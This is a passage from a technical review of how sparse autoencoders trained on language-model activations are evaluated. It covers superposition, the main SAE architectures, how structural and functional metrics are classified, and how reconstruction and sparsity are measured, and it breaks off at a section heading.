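# Structural and functional metrics for evaluating sparse autoencoders in language models

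## What is a sparse autoencoder, and why is its quality hard to measure?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on vectors of numbers from inside a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, and researchers hope that each entry will mean something a person can name. The technique is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into parts that people can understand. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) traces its use on language models to late 2023, when researchers applied it to small ones. In 2024, Anthropic trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, OpenAI on GPT-4 and Google DeepMind on Gemma 2. Researchers still have no agreed way to tell whether an SAE is good.

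### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers for every token. This vector, called the activation, contains what the model has computed about the token up to that point. In some layers each number is the output of one neuron, so the obvious way to interpret an activation is to look at the text on which each neuron fires.

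Interpreting a language model one neuron at a time works badly because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer model with 512 neurons that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which says that language models represent more features than they have dimensions. A feature is something the model itself represents, such as the fact that the text is in French. Under this hypothesis, each feature has a direction in the space of activations instead of its own neuron. A space of n dimensions can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that the number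 of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Because these directions are not exactly perpendicular, reading one feature also picks up traces of the others, which is called interference.

Interference causes little error if features are rarely active together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features in two dimensions, their directions 120° apart. A feature's reading is the projection of the activation onto its direction, with negative values set to zero. If only the first feature is active, at strength t, the projections are t, −t/2 and −t/2, so removing the negatives gives the correct readings. If two features are active at strength t, each reads as t/2. If all three are equally active, the directions cancel and the activation is zero, so no method could distinguish this token from one with no active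 features.

Small networks can learn such arrangements in training. Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon.

Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, though. Shi and colleagues note that rotating two perfectly separate feature directions by 45° makes every neuron respond to both features, even though the features still don't overlap. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could fire at a time, which eliminates superposition, and still got polysemantic neurons. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that their toy results might not carry over to real networks. So the case for SAEs rests on an assumption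 about activations. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) states it as having far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features.

### From activation to code and back

If the bet is right, an activation is roughly a weighted sum of a few directions out of a very large set, and the task is to find the set. An SAE attempts this in two steps. Let $x$ be an activation of $n$ numbers. The encoder turns it into a code $z$ of $m$ numbers, where $m$ is usually much larger than $n$:

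$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

The $m$ entries of the code are called latents. Each row of the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a template that the encoder compares with the activation. The vector $b_{\text{enc}}$ holds one offset per latent, and each offset makes its latent easier or harder to activate. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. A latent is active on a token when its value is above zero.

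The decoder then builds the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, an approximation of the original activation:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\, v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the $i$-th column of the matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ and is called the decoder direction of latent $i$. It is the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction, scaled by the latent's value $z_i$. The vector $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a constant that goes into every reconstruction. Training adjusts both matrices and both offsets to make the following loss small over a large collection of activations (8 billion of them, in the work of Bricken and colleagues):

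$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second, the sparsity penalty, is the sum of all latent values multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, the sparsity coefficient. Training uses no labels, such as whether a text is in French or contains a citation.

The encoder must infer thousands of unknown values from a few hundred known ones. This is feasible only because most of the unknown values are zero, and even then solving the problem exactly is computationally intractable in general. Bricken and colleagues chose a crude encoder partly because they worried that a stronger algorithm might recover structure that the language model, whose own layers resemble an SAE's encoder, cannot use.

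The dictionary size $m$ of an SAE is its number of latents, which sets how many different directions are available. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on the same 512 neurons. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, and found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error. Dictionary size can overstate how many latents are in use, because some stop firing during training and never recover. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier SAE with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive.

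The other number is L0, the average number of latents active per token. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark suite for SAEs, gives 20 to 200 as the typical range. At a dictionary size of 65,000 and an L0 of 40, about one latent in 1,600 is active on an average token. In the SAE above, $\lambda$ controls L0 indirectly. Raising $\lambda$ leaves fewer latents active but makes the reconstruction worse.

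The penalty is also a somewhat imperfect substitute for L0. Counting active latents gives training no gradient, so the loss adds up their values instead. But this penalises a latent for being strongly active as well as for being active at all, which makes the trained values too small, a bias called shrinkage. Training can also lower the penalty without activating fewer latents, because halving a latent's values and doubling the length of its decoder direction halves that latent's penalty and leaves the reconstruction unchanged. The standard way to prevent this is to hold every decoder direction at length one.

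### The main architectures

Much of the work on SAEs since 2023 has modified this recipe, often to try to eliminate shrinkage. Six versions appear repeatedly in the evaluation literature.

- The ReLU SAE is the one above, with a ReLU in the encoder and a penalty on the sum of latent values.
- A Gated SAE, the subject of *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), has one part of the encoder that selects which latents are active and another that computes their values, so that the penalty can fall on the selection alone.
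- In a JumpReLU SAE, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, introduced, each latent has a learned threshold, below which its value becomes zero and above which it stays untouched, and the loss penalises the number of active latents itself.
- A TopK SAE keeps the k largest latents on each token and zeroes the rest, which fixes L0 at k and removes the need for a sparsity penalty.
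- BatchTopK, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, applies the same rule to a whole batch of tokens at once, so that k is only an average and a single token can use more latents or fewer.
- A Matryoshka SAE, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, named after the Russian nesting dolls, learns nested dictionaries together, each of which must reconstruct the activation without help from the latents outside it.

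These variants are less distinct than their names suggest. Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that a Gated SAE whose two encoder parts share weights is equivalent to a JumpReLU SAE. A BatchTopK SAE is also close to a JumpReLU SAE after training, because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, it then uses a single global threshold so that the code for one token does not depend on the other tokens in the batch. The Matryoshka approach changes the loss and leaves the choice of encoder open; its inventors combined it with BatchTopK on Gemma 2. BatchTopK lets the number of active latents vary from token to token, and in the 2024 experiments some tokens had a single active latent while others had more than 80.

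### No list of true features

A researcher can test an ordinary classifier by comparing its answers with the correct ones on data it has not seen. The same test for an SAE would need a list of the language model's features and a record of which ones are active at each token, but nobody has such a list. According to Karvonen and colleagues, this is why researchers both train and judge SAEs by proxies. There are now two families of these proxies, structural and functional.

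Early on, Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that would measure SAE quality as test loss measures model quality elsewhere in machine learning, but they reported finding nothing satisfactory. One candidate, the total information needed to describe the SAE and the data, did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed, and it could favour SAEs with hundreds of active latents per token over much sparser ones. They settled on inspecting latents by hand, while also monitoring how often latents fired, the reconstruction error, and results on toy models where they knew the correct answer.

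It is unclear what should count as a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. Defining a feature as any function of the input is too loose, since it makes "cat plus car" as much a feature as "cat". Defining it as any property that people understand is too narrow, since a model of protein folding may use chemical structure that no one understands yet. They tentatively settled on properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. This may be the best of the three definitions, but it is hard to check anything against it because nobody has such a network.

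An example from Bricken and colleagues shows the difference between a concept and a latent. The *concept* is Arabic script, which people can recognise, and can test for because the script has its own blocks of character codes. The *latent* is number 3450 in one particular SAE. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active, and 98% of those on which its value is above 5. The latent matches the concept well but not completely. In a random sample, it was inactive on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, where another latent was active instead.

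The *feature* is whatever the language model itself represents, and we have less evidence about it. The latent is clearly related to something real in the model, because setting it to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and a second model, trained from a different random start, yielded a very similar latent. But the model may have one feature for Arabic script, which the SAE has split in two, or it may have separate features for the article and for the rest, in which case the SAE is right. Measuring how well the latent matches the concept can't settle this, because we defined the concept ourselves and the model's features may not match it.

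The training loss does not show whether an SAE is good either, because none of its terms depend on what the latents mean. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an infinitely large dictionary has a latent for every possible activation. This SAE would reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent per token, so no other SAE could beat it on reconstruction and sparsity together, but it would be a lookup table that explains nothing.

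Milder versions occur at realistic sizes. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) gives a toy example with two features, A and B, that sometimes occur together. An SAE with one latent for each feature activates two latents when both are present, while an SAE with three latents, for A alone, B alone and the combination, never activates more than one. The second SAE therefore has a lower L0 and scores better on a training objective that penalizes the number of active latents, even though the data contain only two features.

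Something similar happens to general categories. Feature splitting is the replacement of one latent in a small SAE by several narrower latents in a larger one. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, that split in a larger dictionary into one latent for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text. Bussmann and colleagues, in the Matryoshka paper, use punctuation as their example: a large SAE may have latents for commas, periods and question marks and none for punctuation marks as such, even if the language model uses the general category. (In a related failure, feature absorption, the general latent survives but goes silent on the cases that a narrower latent has taken over.)

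Splitting is not necessarily a mistake, since the language model may also represent the finer distinctions. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) reports that larger SAEs contain both finer versions of the smaller SAEs' latents and entirely new latents, so the smaller SAEs had missed some features. According to the Matryoshka paper, when the dictionary size doubles, only about a third of the latents in the larger dictionary are new. Reconstruction error cannot show that either size is correct.

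Researchers can be sure of the true features only when they choose them. They can generate artificial activations from a chosen set of features and test whether an SAE recovers those features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) did this and found that current architectures often fail to recover the features, and that good reconstruction does not guarantee recovery. This result seems to me too strong to dismiss as an artefact of training, but it comes from data that people designed. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses more realistic data, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, many of them arranged in hierarchies and 34 active on average. By its estimate, that is about as crowded as Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model, would be with a billion features, though nobody knows how many features Gemma 2 2B has.

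## What makes a metric structural or functional?

For a real language model, then, researchers have only indirect measures. Shu and colleagues list more than twenty in their survey and sort them into structural and functional metrics. They define both categories briefly, and several of the metrics don't fit the definitions well.

A structural metric, in their account, shows whether an SAE "behaves as intended during training". Training rewards accurate reconstruction and a sparse code, so both are measured. For reconstruction, they list the distance and angle between the activation and its reconstruction, the share of variance preserved, the ratio of the two vectors' lengths, and the change in the language model's predictions when the reconstruction replaces the activation. For sparsity, they list L0, how often each latent fires, and the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction.

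A functional metric measures whether an SAE is useful for analysing a model. Some functional metrics measure interpretability, which is whether latents correspond to distinct concepts. A researcher can have a second language model describe a latent and then test the description (automated interpretability), or can train a probe, a simple classifier, to read a concept such as a profession from a few latents (sparse probing). Others measure robustness, which is whether the SAE works outside its training conditions. Shu and colleagues also put two practical tasks under robustness. Unlearning suppresses latents to remove a model's knowledge of a subject, and spurious correlation removal deletes latents to remove a bias from a classifier, such as guessing a person's profession from their gender.

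### Training target or preserved property?

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) applies the same split to SAEs trained on image models, citing the survey, but defines structural metrics differently. In this paper, structural metrics test whether the SAE's representation preserves properties of the original embedding space, which is the paper's term for the space of activations. Its definition of functional metrics is close to the survey's and covers whether the representation is interpretable and practically useful.

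Reconstruction error satisfies both definitions of "structural", so the change in definition is easy to miss. L0 satisfies the survey's definition because all the common architectures push towards a sparse code. It doesn't satisfy Klotz and colleagues' definition because it doesn't compare the code with the original activation, which is usually dense and so has no sparsity to preserve. An SAE that activated 40 random latents on every token would have the same L0 as a good SAE that activated 40. Klotz and colleagues do not apply their definition strictly, since their introduction gives sparsity as an example of what structural metrics assess.

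Neighbourhood alignment has the opposite problem. It measures whether activations that are close neighbours stay close after the SAE encodes them, which is plainly a form of preservation, but the usual training loss has no term for it. Klotz and colleagues describe the metric alongside the structural ones in their review of earlier work, but count it among the "functional proxy metrics" in their experiments.

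Under the survey's definition, whether a metric counts as structural also depends on which SAE is being measured. Shu and colleagues describe end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to keep the language model's output distribution unchanged. The basic version has no loss term for the distance between activation and reconstruction. They also describe a method that trains several SAEs in parallel and rewards them for learning similar decoder directions, and another whose loss includes the effect of interventions on latents. Read literally, the definition would make squared error structural for an ordinary SAE but not for a basic end-to-end one, and would make any functional metric structural once someone trained on it. For a TopK SAE, L0 equals k by design, so we learn nothing about how training went from measuring it.

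Preservation is the more stable of the two ideas, but it leaves out sparsity. Both groups of researchers count sparsity as structural, so a usable definition has to include it.

### The disputed cases

Loss recovered is the share of the language model's prediction ability that survives when reconstructions replace activations. The survey classifies this kind of measure as structural, under reconstruction, although it concerns the model's behaviour rather than the geometry of its activations. A reconstruction can be very close to the activation and still harm predictions if the model relies on the small part that is missing. Gao and colleagues found that, at a fixed L0, squared error and the harm to predictions follow a clean power law as the dictionary grows. In the same experiments, however, TopK SAEs did less harm than other architectures at the same squared error.

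How we classify loss recovered affects our answer to the larger question of whether structural scores predict functional ones. If it is functional, the power law is already an example of such a prediction. I think it is better classified as structural, because it is measured against the original model's own performance and the calculation doesn't depend on what any latent means. In that case, the power law only shows that two measures of fidelity agree.

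Shu and colleagues classify similarity between decoder directions under interpretability, although it is purely geometric, because two latents with nearly parallel decoder directions may represent the same concept. High similarity is a fair warning sign, but its absence does not show that the latents are meaningful. Random vectors in a space of several hundred dimensions are almost perpendicular to each other, so an SAE with random decoder directions would have meaningless latents but still show very little duplication.

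The survey also counts generalisation as functional. It describes testing whether an SAE trained on short texts still works on longer ones, and whether an SAE trained on a base model still works on the version fine-tuned to follow instructions. Researchers usually measure reconstruction in these tests too, but on different data. The result matters to someone who wants to study a chat model with an SAE from its base model, but practical importance can't be what makes a metric functional, because ordinary reconstruction error would then be functional as well.

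Papers disagree most sharply over whether probing is structural or functional. Klotz and colleagues include "recovery of known features" among the structural metrics and cite Gao and colleagues, among others. Gao and colleagues' matching test uses 61 labelled datasets on subjects such as sentiment and the language of a text. For each dataset, they trained a probe on every latent separately and kept the best result. This is sparse probing with a single latent. Karvonen and colleagues name it as a model for the sparse probing in SAEBench, and Shu and colleagues classify the SAEBench version as functional.

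A metric that tests whether an SAE's code keeps information from the activation, such as the sentiment of a text, is arguably structural because it measures what the SAE has preserved. This argument is strongest when researchers already know what the model represents. For example, some have tested SAEs on models that play board games, where the state of the board supplies the correct answers.

A one-latent probe tests more than whether an SAE preserves a concept. An SAE could preserve sentiment perfectly and still fail because it spreads sentiment over fifty latents. The researcher also has to choose the concepts, and Gao and colleagues concede that their metric relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural. A probe trained on the whole reconstruction would come much closer to testing preservation.

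Klotz and colleagues also list "ablation-based diagnostics" as structural, whereas the survey puts targeted probe perturbation, which relies on ablation, under interpretability. Ablating parts of an SAE can serve quite different measurements. Targeted probe perturbation deletes the latents most relevant to one labelled class and checks whether the probe for that class loses accuracy while the others keep working. Gao and colleagues, who used no labels, deleted active latents one at a time in GPT-2 small and measured how widely the effect spread over the model's predictions for sixteen tokens. Deleting a latent affected the equivalent of 10–14% of the possible outputs, compared with 60% for deleting a single coordinate of the activation. They considered narrow effects a good sign because they hypothesized that a model's natural features each influence only a few outputs.

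A different problem with the survey is that its short descriptions of two entries do not match the tests. It says that RAVEL, like automated interpretability, uses a language model to write and grade descriptions of latents. As Karvonen and colleagues describe and implement it, RAVEL involves no descriptions. It transfers latent values from one city to another and checks, for example, whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) likewise describes RAVEL as a test of disentanglement, causal effect and isolation.

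The survey also presents feature absorption as a check on whether one latent captures several independent concepts. Karvonen and colleagues use it to measure almost the opposite fault, in which a latent misses cases it should cover. For example, a latent for words that begin with S might fire on 95% of them but not on an arbitrary 5%. Both metrics are functional under either description, and the table below follows Karvonen and colleagues on both.

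### Three questions to ask of a metric

Most of these cases are easier to classify if we ask what the metric compares, what standard it uses to score the result, and whether someone has to supply labels or a judge.

Whether a metric is structural or functional depends mostly on the standard used to judge the SAE. The metric is structural if that standard is the original model or a rule about the SAE's own code and dictionary, such as having few active latents or no duplicates. It is functional if the standard is a concept that people chose or a task that they want done. Asking whether a metric needs labels is a practical check, because information about where a concept occurs has to come from a source such as an annotated dataset or a language model acting as judge. Next-token prediction is still structural under this check because ordinary text supplies the correct answers without anyone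 deciding which concepts matter.

| Metric | What it compares | Standard | Labels or judge | In the survey | By these questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, variance explained | Reconstruction and activation | Original activation | No | Structural | Structural |
| Length ratio | Lengths of the two vectors | Original activation | No | Structural | Structural |
| Loss recovered, KL divergence | Predictions with and without the SAE | Original model | No | Structural | Structural |
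| L0 | Number of active latents | Few | No | Structural | Structural |
| Firing frequency | Activity of each latent across tokens | Neither never nor nearly always | No | Structural | Structural |
| Neighbourhood alignment | Neighbours before and after encoding | Original activations | No | Not listed | Structural |
| Decoder similarity | Pairs of decoder directions | No near-duplicates | No | Functional | Structural |
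| Reconstruction on unfamiliar data | Reconstruction and activation | Original activation | No | Functional | Structural |
| Ablation sparsity | Predictions before and after deleting a latent | Few outputs affected | No | Not listed | Structural, with doubts |
| Automated interpretability | A description and the latent's activity | Description predicts activity | Judge | Functional | Functional |
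| Sparse probing | A few latents and a concept | Chosen concept | Labels | Functional | Functional |
| Feature absorption | Latents and first letters of words | No missed cases | Labels | Functional | Functional |
| RAVEL | Answers before and after a transfer of latent values | One attribute changes, others stay | Labels | Functional | Functional |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Probes before and after ablation | Only the target class suffers | Labels | Functional | Functional |
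| Spurious correlation removal | A biased classifier before and after ablation | Accuracy on the intended concept | Labels | Functional | Functional |
| Unlearning | Test answers before and after suppressing latents | One subject lost, others kept | Labels | Functional | Functional |

Under these questions, decoder similarity and reconstruction on unfamiliar data each move to the other category. Ablation sparsity is harder to classify. It counts as structural because it needs no labels and its standard is a rule about the effects of latents. But that rule is a guess about how language models compute, and someone who rejects the guess has no reason to care about the score.

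L0 is a structural metric, even though people want sparse codes largely because they can read them. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) derives five criteria, including sparsity, from what a usable explanation requires, because an explanation with a thousand terms would be unusable even if every latent in it had a clear meaning. But L0 doesn't measure meaning, since the number of active latents would stay the same if every latent responded to nonsense.

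A further metric from Gao and colleagues is designed to be both structural and functional. They first automatically generated a simple explanation for each latent, in the form of short token patterns with wildcards. They then replaced the latent's real values with the values that the pattern predicted, decoded the result, and measured how well GPT-2 small still predicted text. Like loss recovered, this metric is based on the model's ability to predict text, but a latent can contribute only as much as its explanation captures. An SAE whose latents nobody can explain would therefore score poorly even if it reconstructed everything. Larger and sparser SAEs did better on this test. However, token patterns are a very limited kind of explanation, so a latent for an abstract idea could score poorly even if the SAE represented that idea well.

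### Other groupings

SAEBench groups its metrics into four categories, which Karvonen and colleagues call capabilities. Reconstruction contains loss recovered, and interpretability contains the test with a language model as judge. Concept detection contains sparse probing and absorption. Feature disentanglement, which is about whether independent concepts have separate latents, contains unlearning, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. RAVEL is missing from their list of categories, but their description implies that it tests disentanglement. Seven of the eight metrics are functional, so the four categories mostly subdivide the functional metrics.

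SAEBench improves on the survey in at least one respect by grouping spurious correlation removal with targeted probe perturbation. The survey classifies the first under robustness and the second under interpretability, although both test whether deleting a small set of latents removes one concept while preserving another. SAEBench also treats L0 as a condition to control for, so lower values are not better in themselves. Karvonen and colleagues recommend comparing SAEs at several levels of sparsity because many of the other scores correlate strongly with it.

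Other researchers classify even the same metrics differently. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a training method to reduce feature splitting and absorption, uses SAEBench's code but replaces its concept detection category with one for feature hierarchy. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* leaves absorption out of its audit on the grounds that the metric diagnoses one specific failure and does not measure general quality. Karvonen and colleagues partly agree, since they call both absorption and sparse probing diagnostic.

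A simpler split, in use by 2024, separates faithfulness from interpretability. A faithful SAE reflects the structure of the language model, and an interpretable one matches how people understand language. Reconstruction error and the loss measures assess faithfulness, while probing, automated explanations and L0 assess interpretability. L0 is a very rough proxy, included because latents tend to make sense to people only when the code is sparse.

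This split is attractive because it names the two things people want from an SAE, whereas "structural" and "functional" describe kinds of measurement. But a single number can be evidence for both. Zhang and Wang use reconstruction fidelity as a proxy for completeness, meaning that the dictionary covers all the relevant concepts, and they argue that many existing metrics are proxies for several criteria. It is also unclear which metrics count as faithfulness metrics when the researcher knows in advance what the model represents, as with the board games. An advantage of sorting metrics by standard of comparison is that one can do it by reading the procedure, without first deciding what a score is evidence for.

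"Functional" also covers both whether people can understand the latents and whether the latents are useful for tasks, which some researchers treat separately. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) distinguishes the interpretability of individual latents from their utility in downstream tasks, and counts sparse probing as one of those tasks. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) use three tests, for approximation, control and interpretability. They ran the tests on a single task in GPT-2 small. The model is given a sentence that names two people, one of whom gives something to the other, and has to predict the recipient's name. As a benchmark, they built a second dictionary from labels for the names and their order.

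Makelov and colleagues' approximation test is structural in spirit, though it measures performance on one task rather than on text in general. They first replaced activations with reconstructions to see whether the reconstructions are sufficient for the task. They then removed the reconstructions, leaving only their average and the part of the activation that the SAE had missed, to see whether the task fails. Loss recovered covers only the first of these two checks. They note that the test makes very few assumptions and can evaluate the dictionary only as a whole. A bad result is a fundamental failure, but a good one doesn't show whether the SAE has separated any concepts.

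The control test is designed not to depend on what the latents mean. For each sentence, an optimisation procedure chooses which latents to remove and which to add so that the model behaves as if the sentence had contained a different name. The procedure may choose different latents for every sentence, whether or not they are interpretable. The test measures how closely the model's behaviour matches its behaviour after a direct replacement of the activation, and how few latents and how small an edit this takes. Without limits on the number of latents and the size of the edit, the test would be trivial, because one could swap out the whole activation.

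The interpretability test then checks whether individual latents match properties of the sentence, such as which name comes first. The SAEs had interpretable latents for the task, but these gave less control over the model than the dictionary built from labels. Changing a name required editing fewer latents in SAEs trained on task sentences than in SAEs trained on general text, but both kinds fell short of the benchmark.

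## How are reconstruction and sparsity measured?

Most papers that propose a new kind of SAE first report how closely its reconstructions match the activations and how many latents it uses to produce them. Both are easy to compute because they require only the SAE, the language model and some ordinary text. They are harder to interpret, partly because papers use the same name for different calculations, and partly because a small error in the activation can make the model's predictions much worse.

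### Distance, direction and length

Mean squared error (MSE) is the squared distance between an activation $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat{x}$, averaged over tokens and usually also over the $n$ numbers in the vector:

$$\text{MSE} = \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{n}\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2\right]$$

An MSE means little without knowing the scale of the activations. If every activation and every reconstruction were twice as long, the MSE would be four times as large and the SAE would be no worse. Researchers therefore often divide the error by that of a trivial competitor, which outputs the mean activation $\bar{x}$ for every token. This gives the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), and subtracting it from one gives the explained variance:

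$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert_2^2}, \qquad \text{explained variance} = 1-\text{FVU}$$

Two further measures treat direction and length separately. Cosine similarity is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, and the L2 ratio compares their lengths:

$$\cos(x,\hat{x}) = \frac{x\cdot\hat{x}}{\lVert x\rVert_2\,\lVert\hat{x}\rVert_2}, \qquad \text{L2 ratio} = \frac{\lVert\hat{x}\rVert_2}{\lVert x\rVert_2}$$

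Suppose an activation has two numbers, $x = (3, 4)$, and an SAE reconstructs it as $(2.7, 3.6)$. The original has length 5 and the reconstruction has length 4.5, so the L2 ratio is 0.9. The cosine is $22.5/(5 \times 4.5) = 1$, the maximum, because the two vectors point in the same direction. The error is $(0.3, 0.4)$, and its squared length is 0.25, or 1% of the activation's squared length of 25. If another SAE reconstructs the same activation as $(2.6, 4.3)$, its error is just as long but perpendicular to the activation.

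| Measure | Reconstruction (2.7, 3.6) | Reconstruction (2.6, 4.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Squared error relative to squared length | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Cosine similarity | 1 | 0.995 |
| L2 ratio | 0.9 | 1.005 |

Squared error is the same in both cases, even though multiplying by a constant would completely correct the first reconstruction and barely improve the second. Cosine similarity alone would not show the first SAE's shrinkage.

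An L2 ratio below one can also occur without shrinkage. If an SAE gives its active latents the values that minimise squared error, the remaining error is perpendicular to the reconstruction, so by Pythagoras the reconstruction must be shorter than the original. If the error accounts for a fifth of the original's squared length, the ratio is $\sqrt{0.8}$, or about 0.89, even though larger latent values would not reduce the error. Gao and colleagues tested for shrinkage more directly by fixing the decoder and the set of active latents, then searching for the latent values that minimised squared error. In ReLU SAEs, these values were larger on average than the encoder's, which indicates shrinkage. In TopK SAEs, they showed no bias in either direction.

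### The same name for different calculations

Papers disagree about what to divide the error by. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, trained 256 SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Their explained variance divides by the squared length of the activation and does not subtract the mean:

$$1-\frac{\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\lVert x\rVert_2^2}$$

The denominator in the Llama Scope definition is larger on average than the usual one unless the mean activation is zero, so the score is higher for the same reconstruction error. An SAE that output the mean activation for every token would have an explained variance of zero under the usual definition, but could score about 0.5 under the Llama Scope definition if the mean's squared length were half the average squared length of the activations.

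Preprocessing also affects the measured reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues scale every activation to length one before computing errors, so each token counts equally. He and colleagues scale all activations by one constant, so long activations still count more than short ones.

*Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a blog post, compares SAEs with eight active latents per token at the middle layers of two language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. Explained variance is higher in the larger model (0.961 versus 0.807), but so is the relative length of the error (0.576 versus 0.509), so the SAE on the larger model is better by the first measure and worse by the second. The post attributes this to the total variance per token, which is about 18 times larger in the larger model. A few very long activations probably account for much of that variance, because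 if all the activations were about equally long, an explained variance of 0.961 would imply a relative error of 0.2 or less. This is only one comparison, but it is a good reason not to compare explained variance across language models, or across papers without checking the formula.

### Counting active latents

Written as a formula, L0 is

$$L_0 = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\#\{i : z_i > 0\}\,\big]$$

The firing frequency of a latent is the share of tokens on which it is active. The firing frequencies of all $m$ latents sum to L0, so the average latent fires on a fraction $L_0/m$ of tokens. In Llama Scope, where L0 is 50, this is 0.15% of tokens for the SAEs with 32,768 latents and 0.04% for those with 131,072. At the same L0, the latents of a wider SAE therefore fire less often on average, regardless of what they represent.

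Researchers look at both ends of this distribution. A latent that fires on a large share of tokens is usually hard to interpret, and a latent that never fires is dead and wastes capacity. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents could die in large SAEs without preventive measures. To reduce this, they initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the leftover error. With these changes, only 7% of latents were dead in their 16-million-latent SAE.

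The percentage of dead latents depends on how many tokens a latent can go without firing before it is counted as dead. Gao et al. set this threshold at 10 million tokens, others use 500,000, and He et al. count latents as inactive after only 100,000. A latent for a rare topic that fires once in a million tokens would normally be alive by the first standard and inactive by the last.

For Llama Scope, He and colleagues aimed for about 10% inactive latents and for fewer than 2% of latents firing on more than a tenth of tokens. Any SAE of these sizes with an L0 of 50 would meet the second target automatically, because its latents' firing frequencies add up to 50. Fewer than 500 latents can therefore fire that often, which is at most 1.5% of the smaller dictionary and 0.4% of the larger one.

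### The sparsity-fidelity frontier

Suppose one SAE explains 80% of the variance with 40 active latents per token, and another explains 85% with 100. The second may be a better design, or it may only reconstruct better because it uses more latents. To find out, researchers train each design several times with different sparsity coefficients or values of k, and plot reconstruction quality against L0. The best reconstruction at each L0 forms the sparsity-fidelity frontier. One design is clearly better only if its curve is better over the whole range of L0 that people care about. In Llama Scope, for example, TopK SAEs with an L0 of about 50 matched or beat the explained variance of ReLU SAEs with an L0 of about 150.

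The frontier is uninformative at high L0 because, as Gao and colleagues point out, reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches the number of dimensions. That many independent directions can build any vector. They also warn against comparing the errors of SAEs with different dictionary sizes as if the task were the same. Choosing 50 latents out of 131,072 conveys about 100 more bits than choosing 50 out of 32,768, so the larger SAE can describe each activation in more detail at the same L0.

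Training one SAE and changing its L0 afterwards saves computation but can give a misleading curve. Gao and colleagues took TopK SAEs trained with one value of k and ran them with another. The error kept falling for values slightly above the training k and then became much worse. With ReLU SAEs, however, training with a weak sparsity penalty and then keeping only the largest latents sometimes worked better than reaching the same L0 by training with a strong penalty. An SAE's position relative to the frontier therefore depends partly on how the researcher arrived at its L0.

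The choice of fidelity measure can also change the shape of the curve. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 models with target L0 values of 80 and 160. Doubling L0 made little difference to explained variance, but when they inserted the reconstructions into the model, its predictions were generally better at the higher L0.

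### From activations to predictions

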